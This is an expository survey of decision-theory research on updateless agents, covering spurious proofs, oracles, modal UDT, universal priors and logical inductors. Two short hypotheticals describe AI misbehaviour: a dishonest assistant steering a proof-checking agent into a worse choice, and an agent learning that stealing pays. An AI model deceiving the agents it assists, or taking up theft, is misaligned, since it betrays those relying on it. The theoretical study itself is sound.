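This agent no longer needs the designer's constant, but it may have to do an enormous search, and it can still fail if misleading proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this difference in length could arise. Suppose U() runs a long calculation before it returns 10. An intended proof has to follow that calculation, but a misleading proof can skip it by relying on the agent never taking that branch.

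The same post shows how a dishonest assistant could exploit an agent that checks every proof perfectly. The agent takes any action that comes with a valid proof that it is best. The assistant looks for a proof of the sentence "action 1 earns $5, and any other action earns at most $5". If the assistant finds one, the agent takes action 1 and the sentence is true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent therefore takes $5 when it could have had $10.

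Because limits on proof length are awkward, an agent might instead use proof length to tell real consequences from misleading ones. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested dismissing an implication if its shortest proof works by disproving the premise or proving the conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that he could make any such test fail by adjusting the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others.

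*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a deeper difficulty, using an agent that chooses between two actions. Action 1 earns 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 earns 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that if it takes action 1, it earns 10. Otherwise it takes action 2. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so action 1 should earn 10.

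But PA can prove that taking action 1 earns 0. If the agent takes action 1, PA must have proved that taking action 1 earns 10. PA can also prove that the agent takes action 1, so it can prove that the agent earns 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the agent earns 0.

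The agent therefore takes action 2. This time, the misleading implication doesn't depend on a proof that the agent avoids action 1. PA has no such proof, because it would have to prove that some sentence is unprovable in PA, which would amount to proving its own consistency. Searching for disproofs of the premise therefore wouldn't reveal the problem.

### The order of the search

Benson-Tilsen shows that the order in which an agent tests possible outcomes can determine what it does. For each action, his agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, using a halting oracle to check whether PA proves that the action leads to each utility. It stores the first utility for which PA proves this, then takes the action with the highest stored utility. PA can prove the true consequence of every action, so the agent always stores a utility for each one.

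Two such agents face the five-and-ten problem. Both test 5 first for the $5 bill, so both store 5 for it. For the $10 bill, one agent tests 0 first and the other tests 10 first.

The agent that tests 10 first gets a yes immediately and stores 10. It takes the $10.

Suppose PA proves that the agent that tests 0 first doesn't take the $10. Then PA proves that taking the $10 implies a payoff of 0, so the agent stores 0 for the $10 bill. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, then the agent doesn't take the $10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

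If an agent tests 0 first for both bills, even the rule for breaking ties matters:

| Tested first for the $5 bill | Tested first for the $10 bill | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |
| 0 | 0 | $5 if ties go to the $5 bill, $10 if ties go to the $10 bill |

The first two agents have the same world, axioms and instruction to take the action with the highest proved utility. They act differently only because they test the utilities in a different order, so the instruction doesn't determine a decision unless the search is also specified.

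The argument requires PA to prove which proof the agent would find first. The oracle makes this easy here, since the agent finds every proof that exists. An agent that looked for short proofs first would take the $10 in this problem, because the genuine proofs are very short. Slepnev's long calculation shows that this method isn't reliable in a more complicated world.

Benson-Tilsen also proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best result for every assignment of utilities to actions. For every action, the agent must start its search with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol greater than any number if there is none. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA could prove that the agent won't take an action, the agent would assign that action the highest utility and have reason to take it. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm starts with the best outcome for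 the same reason. The theorem covers only this simple class of agents, so it doesn't show that every good decision theory needs something like the chicken rule.

### Claims without proofs

Proof-based UDT has no probabilities of its own, but the world program can include them if they are known. For example, the world program for counterfactual mugging can return the expected utility of the agent's policy. The agent can then prove that paying implies an expected utility of 45, so it pays.

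Suppose instead that Omega consults a distant binary digit of π, and that the agent's limit on proof length is too low for it to determine the digit. The agent can prove that refusing implies 0. It can also prove that paying implies either −10 or 100, but not which one. The algorithm only looks for proofs of single outcomes, so it finds none for paying and refuses. An agent that gave each value of the digit a probability of one half would pay.

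Soares and Fallenstein expect similar gaps when other agents are also searching for proofs about what the UDT agent will do, since PA may then be too weak to prove any definite outcome. Even when the agent can find every proof it needs, its predictive power can be a disadvantage. They describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict the human's number and adapt to it, so the human writes 9. The agent proves that writing 1 earns $1 and that any higher number earns nothing, so it writes 1.

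An agent that used probabilities could weigh the unproved claims, but it would have to condition on following policies it may already have ruled out. *Embedded Agency* gives two cases in which a little uncertainty doesn't help. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the misleading proof for that case. Uncertainty about its hardware can also mislead it, much as the one-in-a-million chance of petting a kitten did. If the agent would go right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it takes going right as a sign that it is malfunctioning, so it keeps going left even if the right-hand path is better.

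The agent could instead take each action occasionally, at times it can't predict, and learn what happens. This gives it real evidence, but only about what happens when it acts unexpectedly. *Embedded Agency* imagines such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a small random chance of theft, so the agent could learn from its rare experiments that stealing pays. If it then adopted stealing as its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

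## What changes when the model of computation changes

Slepnev's first agents ran on an ordinary computer and needed an arbitrary limit on proof length. He later dropped the limit by using a halting oracle, which nobody can build. Other versions of UDT rely on other imaginary machines, so a result about one version may not hold for an agent that runs on a different machine. The choice of machine can also affect the prior. A standard prior weights possible worlds by the length of the programs that generate them, and a world with a short program in one language may have a long one in another.

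### What the halting oracle adds

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, both the agent A() and the world U() can call the oracle. U() needs access because it runs A(). The oracle lets the agent avoid an endless search and also prevents the formal system from proving what the agent does.

If A() were an ordinary program that halts and returns 1, a system S such as PA could prove this by writing out every step of the run, and misleading proofs about A() = 2 would follow. Without an oracle, an agent can only try to finish its search before it reaches those misleading proofs.

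S can't prove, step by step, how an agent that uses the oracle runs. Whenever the oracle's answer is that S has no proof of some sentence, the next step depends on a fact that S can't prove without proving its own consistency. We can work out that Slepnev's agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because we assume that S is sound. That assumption isn't available within S, so S can't prove what the agent will do.

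This lets Slepnev define the best action relative to S. If S proves that some action is best, the agent takes it. The definition doesn't help when S can prove too little, which often happens when several agents reason about each other. According to a comment under the post, the prisoner's dilemma is trivial for agents with the same program and payoffs, moderately difficult if their programs differ, and very difficult if their payoffs differ.

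Another commenter suggested dealing with misleading proofs by adding coin tosses. With a small probability p, a program that acts at random takes over from the agent, so every action has some chance of happening. But the code for Newcomb's problem runs the agent twice, once to predict and once to choose. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, p is 0.002, and takeovers in the two runs are independent. If the choosing run takes one box, a random program must have taken over that run. This is no evidence about the predicting run, which still returns "one box" with a probability of only 0.001. Taking one box therefore looks worth $1,000 and taking both looks worth $2,000. Someone replied that the two runs would need correlated coin tosses to avoid this, which is unrealistic when the copies are separate agents.

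### Agents as formulas

Slepnev later rewrote his agent in *provability logic*, which adds the symbol □, for "PA proves", to ordinary logic. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation with a world that pays 10 if the agent takes action a₁ and 5 if it takes a₂. The agent takes a₁ if PA proves that doing so leads to 10, and otherwise takes a₂. If a means "the agent takes a₁" and u means "the world pays 10", the two programs become

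a ↔ □(a → u)

u ↔ a

Replacing u with a in the first line gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a because it is a tautology, so a is true. The agent takes a₁ and gets 10.

The world's formula mentions a directly because the world runs the agent. The agent's formula mentions u only inside □ because the agent can't run the world and has to prove things about it. When every mention of the unknown is inside □, a theorem of provability logic guarantees that the equation has a solution and that all its solutions are provably equivalent. This version, called *modal UDT*, needs a halting oracle to act, but an ordinary computer can calculate what it would do by finding the solution and evaluating it.

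We can calculate small cases by hand, one level at a time. At level 0, we count every statement that begins with □ as true. At each later level, we count □X as true if X was true at all the lower levels. The answer eventually stops changing, and that final value is correct.

Now suppose that the world pays 10 for a₂ instead. Then u ↔ ¬a, and the agent's formula simplifies to a ↔ □¬a.

| Does the agent take a₁? | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
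|---|---|---|---|---|
| World pays 10 for a₁ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| World pays 10 for a₂ | yes | no | no | no |

In the second world the agent takes a₂ and again gets 10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the answer at level 0 would be "yes" and the agent would take the first action it tested.

### When modal UDT is optimal

A decision problem is *provably extensional* if provability logic can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The main result about modal UDT is that for every such problem, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best outcome that any action leads to.

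The simplest such axiom lists the outcome of each action. It lets the agent prove that the best action leads to the best achievable outcome. The agent searches from the best conceivable outcome downwards, so it stops at the best achievable one unless it has already stopped at a better one. It can't have done that, because it would then take the corresponding action and, since its axioms are true, get an outcome that no action leads to.

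An axiom that lists the outcomes gives the agent the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves something stronger. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival agent that provability logic can describe in the same way, provided modal UDT's axioms let it prove which action the rival takes and what the rival gets. According to a comment there, the designer doesn't need special axioms for each problem, only a strong enough claim that PA is consistent. The weakest such claim is that PA doesn't prove a contradiction. The next is that PA doesn't prove that PA proves a contradiction, and so on. In the calculation by levels, adding the nth claim amounts to ignoring the first n levels. If the answers have settled by then, the agent can prove them. The comments also say the result should hold for a modal agent that uses the chicken rule instead of searching from the best outcome down.

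The designer has to know the problem before choosing the axioms, because no fixed choice is strong enough for every problem. Suppose a world pays 10 to any agent that *doesn't* do what modal UDT with plain PA would do there. Modal UDT with plain PA never gets the 10, since it can't differ from itself. If d means that it takes a₁, then d ↔ □¬d, so it takes a₂, as in the second row of the table. Taking a₁ would have earned 10. An agent that also has the axiom "PA is consistent" can ignore level 0, prove that a₁ earns 10, and take it. But that agent fails in the same way in a world that pays 10 for differing from it. Both problems are provably extensional, because each pays every agent according to its action alone.

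The result also requires the world to run the agent rather than predict its action by searching for proofs. One world might pay if PA proves that the agent takes a₁, and another if PA proves that it takes a₂. An agent can succeed in either world by always taking the action that world rewards, but no modal agent succeeds in both. At level 0 every statement that begins with □ is true, so the agent takes the same action in both worlds. If that action is a₁, then "the agent takes a₂" is false at level 0 of the second world, and PA can't prove it. If it is a₂, the agent fails in the first world for the same reason.

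The standard examples in updateless decision theory all contain predictors, so this condition matters. The usual code for Newcomb's problem meets it because the prediction line calls A(). If Omega instead reasons about the agent's code, the optimality result no longer applies.

### Oracles that answer at random

A halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict programs that use the same oracle. This becomes a problem when two equally powerful agents interact. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, the first would always match the second's choice and the second would always avoid a match, which is impossible.

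Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program gives it the code of a program M, which may call the same oracle, and a probability p. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules whenever M is certain to halt and return 0 or 1:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
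- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows both answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for all such programs at once.

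An agent can use a reflective oracle to compare two actions, 0 and 1. Its utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program E that simulates the world after each action and returns 1 with probability

(u(action 1) − u(action 0) + 1) / 2

The probability that E returns 1 is greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and takes the action it returns. For example, if action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. The simulated world can contain other agents of the same kind without causing an endless loop, because each makes only one call to the oracle.

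Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents built like this always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, with the randomness coming from the oracle. The theory needn't treat players as a special kind of object, since they are just programs in the world.

### Several possible oracles

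Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Suppose two such agents play the button game, where they earn $10 if both press green, $5 if both press red and nothing if they press different colors. One oracle leads both to press green, and another leads both to press red. A third makes each press green with probability 1/3, which earns $3.33 on average. The agents' code is the same in all three cases, and all three oracles satisfy the definition. Reflective oracles let the agents predict each other, but they don't solve the coordination problem that led Dai to UDT 1.1.

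The oracle's answers are less constrained for programs that may never halt. Suppose a program returns 0 with probability 0.5, returns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. A stronger definition that covers such programs requires the oracle to divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs but allows any division, so the probability it assigns to 1 can be any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5.

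Even so, ordinary programs can approximate some reflective oracles. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the definition to programs with more than two outputs and show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of estimates that converge on the oracle's behaviour, although it cannot compute how close the current estimate is.

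These oracles make it possible to build players that learn about each other without contradiction and without knowing the rules of the game in advance. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within a small margin ε of the best response to the others converges to 1. But pressing red is a best response to someone who presses red, so this convergence doesn't guarantee the $10. The players must also all consult the same oracle, which is a strong assumption for agents that have never met.

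### An updateless agent with a reflective oracle

The agents that compare actions in this way are causal, so they defect against their own copies. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, x is 1 if the agent defects and 0 if it cooperates, y records its copy's choice in the same way, and the agent's payoff is x − 10y. Defecting adds 1 whatever y is, so both defect and get −9, although both would get 0 if they cooperated.

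We can make the agent updateless by changing what it simulates. The agent chooses by asking the oracle about E. It now runs the whole world program twice, once with a modified oracle that always answers 1 to that question and once with one that always answers 0. Since its copy asks the same question, both copies defect in one simulation and both cooperate in the other. The agent compares −9 with 0 and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, if Omega predicts by asking the same question, the agent compares $1,000 with $1,000,000 and takes one box.

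This stops working if Omega predicts less directly, by asking the oracle whether the agent's *program* returns "both boxes" with probability above one half. That is a different question, so the modified oracle gives the same answer as before in both simulations. Since the prediction in the simulations doesn't depend on the agent's choice, the agent takes both boxes. For the same reason, it won't cooperate with a program that is logically equivalent to its own but written slightly differently.

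One possible repair is to require the modified oracle to be reflective too, so that one changed answer changes all the answers that depend on it, but such an oracle may not exist. In the choice between $20 and $15, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so every reflective oracle answers 0, and the agent could not use any of them to work out what would happen if it took the $15. This is the five-and-ten problem again, in a setting with no proofs, where the chicken rule is hard to apply.

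### The invariance theorem

UDT also needs a prior over worlds. One candidate is a *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced for prediction in the 1960s. It relies on a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program if the program is written in the right code. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine U produce x. A universal prior can then give a world x a weight of

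2^(−K_U(x))

so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose someone prefers another universal machine, V. U can run any program for V if an interpreter of, say, c bits comes first, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) + c. The same argument works in the other direction, with a different interpreter. The *invariance theorem* follows: there is a constant c, which depends on U and V but not on x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

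Changing the machine therefore changes each world's weight by a factor of at most 2^c, which is about 10³⁰ when c = 100.

The choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem that bounds the number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence of bits by a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to that bound. Suppose the choice of machine makes a false hypothesis 16 times as probable as the true one at the start. If each observation is twice as likely under the true hypothesis, four observations make the odds even, and further ones soon make the initial bias irrelevant.

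An updateless agent keeps the same benefit in ordinary learning problems, where its policy can respond to each observation separately, but not when it has to weigh a gain in one world against a loss in another.

As an illustration with invented program lengths, the $10 and $100 version of counterfactual mugging can be split into two world programs. In the heads program, Omega asks for $10. In the tails program, Omega runs its prediction and may give the agent $100. If both programs have the same length on machine U, they have equal weights, and paying is worth $45, as before.

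Now suppose that on machine V the heads program is four bits shorter. The weights are 16 to 1, so heads has a probability of 16/17 if these are the only two worlds. Paying is worth

(16 × (−10) + 1 × 100) / 17 ≈ −$3.53

and the agent refuses. With a difference of three bits, the weights would be 8 to 1, paying would be worth about $2.22, and the agent would pay. The answer changes when the ratio passes 10 to 1, or about 3.3 bits.

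Seeing heads doesn't help the updateless agent settle the matter, and neither would a thousand further observations that confirm it, because the agent evaluates its reply to all of them with the original weights. Its answer in this problem depends on the machine, whereas an evidential agent that updates refuses on both machines, because after seeing heads it no longer counts the tails program.

How the designer divides up the worlds matters too. If a single world program tosses a fair coin and contains both branches, changing that program's weight multiplies both branches by the same factor, so the odds between them stay even and paying is still best. If the weights are part of the agent's preferences, as in Dai's original theory, a new universal machine gives the agent different values, and we can't say that either machine makes it mistaken.

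A prior over ordinary programs also leaves out any world that contains an agent with an oracle, so such an agent can't include its own world in that prior. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest a universal prior over programs that can call a reflective oracle, since a predictor with the same oracle could then be part of the world it predicts. Its predictions could depend on the choice of reflective oracle as well as the choice of universal machine.

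### Bad priors that updating doesn't correct

An agent cannot escape the choice of machine simply by updating. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, starts with a universal prior over all computable environments, updates on everything it observes, and maximises its expected future reward. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent has a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions at each step. Their machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions before running the rest of the program on them. For every program that rewards "left" at some step, there is an equally long one that rewards "right". The effects cancel, so every policy has the same expected reward and AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them. Leike and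 Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

Their *dogmatic prior* does more damage. The construction takes any computable policy π and a small number ε. It starts with an ordinary universal prior and adds an environment that behaves exactly as that prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. It gives the new environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the old weights by ε/2.

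While the agent follows π, the new environment and the old prior predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights, and the new environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from π has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

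Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets every third bit right. With ε = 0.01, AIXI's expected reward is about 0.33 for following π and less than 0.01 for anything else. AIXI updates perfectly but still keeps following π, even though random guessing would get half the bits right. The altered machine that causes this needs at most seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs, by Leike and Hutter's formula.

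In this situation, AIXI's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it never takes may not. An updateless agent with the same prior would behave the same way, because these environments respond only to what the agent actually does, so the plan that is best under the prior is still best after updating. The choice of machine affects both agents through their estimates for actions they never take, and it also affects the updateless agent through observations it never makes.

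Some agents avoid the harm that a bad choice of universal machine can do. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, no threat about the future can deter it, and it predicts sequences well. Other agents explore deliberately. One of these, BayesExp, eventually does well on average whatever universal machine it starts with, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weak, because an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap it can't escape and then behaving optimally there.

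Nobody has found a way to identify a "natural" universal machine, which would avoid the problem. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but found that the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring the machine to have a short interpreter on some trusted reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine.

### Which results survive

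In UDT 1.1, the computer matters when the agent assigns the prior's weights and works out the consequences of each policy. Once these are fixed, the final step doesn't depend on the computer, because any machine that compares $45 with $0 finds that $45 is more.

| What changes | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| The universal machine | which functions programs can compute; complexity, up to a constant | the ratio between two worlds' weights, and so whether the agent pays Omega |
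| The axioms, if all are true | the outcome each action leads to in a provably extensional problem | whether modal UDT can prove it and get the best outcome |
| The reflective oracle | each causal agent plays a best response to the others | which equilibrium they play |
| The machine's speed | what a program returns, if it has unlimited time | what an agent finds out before a deadline |

The invariance theorem covers the length of programs but not their speed. A very short program can run for longer than any agent can wait, and an interpreter adds to the running time. Suppose an agent can search for 1,000 steps, and finding the proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 takes 900 steps on one machine. On a machine that needs twice as many steps, the same agent runs out of time before it finds the proof. So a program with a deadline can choose differently on two machines even if they agree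 on every weight.

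## Logical inductors as the source of an agent's beliefs

An agent that runs out of time before it finds a proof still has to act. It could act more sensibly if it assigned probabilities to the claims it hadn't yet proved, and if those probabilities became more accurate as it calculated further. Dai's 2009 algorithm relied on a "mathematical intuition" for these probabilities but didn't say how to build one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a computable method for assigning probabilities to every sentence of a formal language, which looked like the missing part. Dai's theory doesn't require this method and could use another source of mathematical beliefs.

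### A market in sentences

Suppose a slow theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic. By day n it has produced a finite list of theorems, Dₙ, for example all those with a proof of at most n characters. The task is to assign sensible probabilities to sentences that the prover hasn't reached.

The method treats those probabilities as prices. On day n, a market posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. The market must buy and sell at the prices it posts.

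A *trader* is a program that produces orders each day, based on all the prices so far, including that day's. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader can make a profit without determining whether a sentence is true. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 45 cents, it can buy the first and sell the second for a sure profit of 5 cents.

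A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, which makes its shares worth $1, and false at 50 cents or more, which makes them worth nothing. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

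To judge a trader's success, call a way of assigning "true" and "false" to all sentences *plausible* on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Let T₁, …, Tₙ be the trades so far, including the cash paid and received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be their total value under the assignment W. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

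has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the prover publishes the theorem on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk, and from day 10 on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover will never settle. If it buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the prover publishes "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least $10 under every plausible assignment, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

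A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits. This criterion relaxes the standard behind a traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The traditional standard requires the bettor to know all of logic, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem the bettor doesn't can arrange such bets. The new criterion allows the market to lose some money to better-informed traders, but not an unlimited amount to an efficient one.

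### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by calculating what the traders will do and choosing prices that leave them almost nothing to gain. On day n, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget.
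3. It adds all the orders together, after multiplying those of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The total is the order of one combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which this combined order would earn at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Step 4 always succeeds because the orders are continuous. A rule could raise the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lower the price of whatever it sells, within the limits of 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

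Over all days, the combined trader earns less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its other orders can lose at most $2 in total. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

The weights in step 3 affect the prices. Suppose only two traders trade φ. At a price of p, one orders 0.7 − p shares and the other orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. With equal weights, their orders cancel at a price of 0.5. If the first trader has nine times the weight of the second, they cancel at 0.66. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the list or on these exact weights, so a designer can give any efficient trader most of the influence and still have a logical inductor.

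### What the market learns

The criterion implies many properties that a decision theory needs. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would earn at least 20 cents each time and risk less than 40. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems priced at $1 and disprovable sentences at $0.

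A logical inductor learns patterns before the prover confirms them, whereas convergence alone would only require pricing everything at zero until a proof appears. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but may take far longer than n days. A trader can buy a share in one of these claims whenever the price is low, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. The price of the nth claim on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

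When no efficient method can predict which claims in a series are true, the market's prices approach the fraction that are true. If certain very distant decimal digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" stays near 10 cents until the market has had time to compute the digit. An agent needs beliefs like these if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin toss. The prices also come to reflect how claims are related. If exactly one sentence in each group of three is true, the prices in each group come to total about $1, even if the market can't yet determine which sentence is true.

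The market also learns to price sentences about its own prices accurately. If the price of φ is comfortably between 60 and 70 cents, the sentence saying so gets a price close to $1. This works even for sentences that seem paradoxical. For a series of sentences that each state "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the price on day n converges to 80 cents, and no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 80 it will fall on. An agent that chooses by looking at prices needs the market to handle this kind of self-reference, because its action depends on prices that themselves depend on predictions of its action.

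Today's price for a sentence approximately equals the market's expectation of its later price, because an expected rise would already have raised the price. This property resembles the trust in a later self that Demski and colleagues want for their tiling results, but it covers only later beliefs. The button game shows that an agent with accurate beliefs can still have reason to distrust its later choices.

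### Limits of the guarantee

All these properties hold only eventually. If someone sets every price to zero on day 23 and leaves the other days alone, the market is still a logical inductor, because an error on a finite number of days can't give a trader unlimited gains. So the criterion doesn't guarantee good beliefs for an agent whose one important decision falls on day 23.

It is also impossible to compute how long to wait for a provable sentence's price to get close to $1 and stay there. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any small margin, a day after which φ's price would stay within that margin of $1 if φ were provable. One could then determine whether φ is provable by searching for a proof while also trying smaller and smaller margins and checking for a later day on which the price was too low. If φ has no proof, its price converges to something below $1, so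 the second search would succeed once the margin was small enough. But no program can determine provability for every sentence, so the first program can't exist.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm searches through lists of prices by brute force as the number of traders grows, and it doesn't focus on the sentences that matter for a decision. The researchers compare their account with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which nobody can run but which describes an ideal that practical methods can imitate.

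### An agent that consults the market

Even an impractical method can complete a definition. A designer can now take the values of M, the function that links outputs to execution histories in Dai's algorithm, from the market:

M(X, Y, E) = Pₙ(the programs run as E | S(X) = Y)

As with ordinary probabilities, the conditional price Pₙ(φ | ψ) is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Early on, the market might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would give a conditional probability of 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 1. The values of M may therefore at first fail to add up to 1, which McAllister required, but such prices become approximately consistent as the market learns.

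Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests a similar use in games between programs that can read each other's code. In such a game, φ could be "the opponent cooperates", and an agent could be more or less confident in it without waiting for a proof.

The simplest agent of this kind compares the expected utility of each action, conditional on taking it:

action on day n = argmaxₐ Eₙ[U | A = a]

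Here Eₙ is the expectation calculated from the prices on day n. For a utility scaled between 0 and 1, it is approximately the average of the prices of "U > 0", "U > 1/n", "U > 2/n", up to "U > (n − 1)/n". This agent follows evidential decision theory with a logical inductor as the source of its beliefs. It isn't yet updateless about mathematics, because the prices on day n already reflect the theorems in Dₙ.

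### Bets on an action never taken

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tests this agent on the five-and-ten problem, repeated every day. Misleading proofs made the proof-based agent take the $5. With some logical inductors, the inductor-based agent also takes the $5 forever, despite the market's years of experience.

The construction gives one trader most of the wealth. Every day, this trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and, for example, nothing if it takes the $10. Both bets are conditional, so the market cancels each one if the agent doesn't take the action in question.

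A trader can build a conditional bet from ordinary shares. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the $10" costs 2 cents and a share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" costs 1 cent. The price of getting $10, conditional on taking the $10, is then 50%. To push this price down, the rich trader sells two shares in the second sentence and buys one share in the first, which costs nothing overall. If the agent takes the $5, both sentences are false and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the $10, both are true, and the trader owes $2 and receives $1.

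The trader can therefore lose money only if the agent takes the $10. Once the trader has pushed the conditional price down to 10%, with the other 90% on a payoff of nothing, the agent values the $10 bill at $1 and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are correct, and the market cancels those about the $10, so the trader keeps its wealth and does the same the next day.

Better-informed traders don't correct the error, because there is too little money to make from it. As the market learns that the agent takes the $5, the prices of "the agent takes the $10" and "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" both fall towards zero. The criterion requires this but doesn't constrain their ratio. Suppose that on day n the first price is 2^(−n) dollars and the second is a tenth of that. A trader that sells one share at the first price and buys one at the second every day makes less than 90 cents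 in total, and traders with little wealth can't place orders large enough to move the prices much.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. This result doesn't apply here, because the axioms determine what the agent takes each day, and the inductor correctly becomes certain of it.

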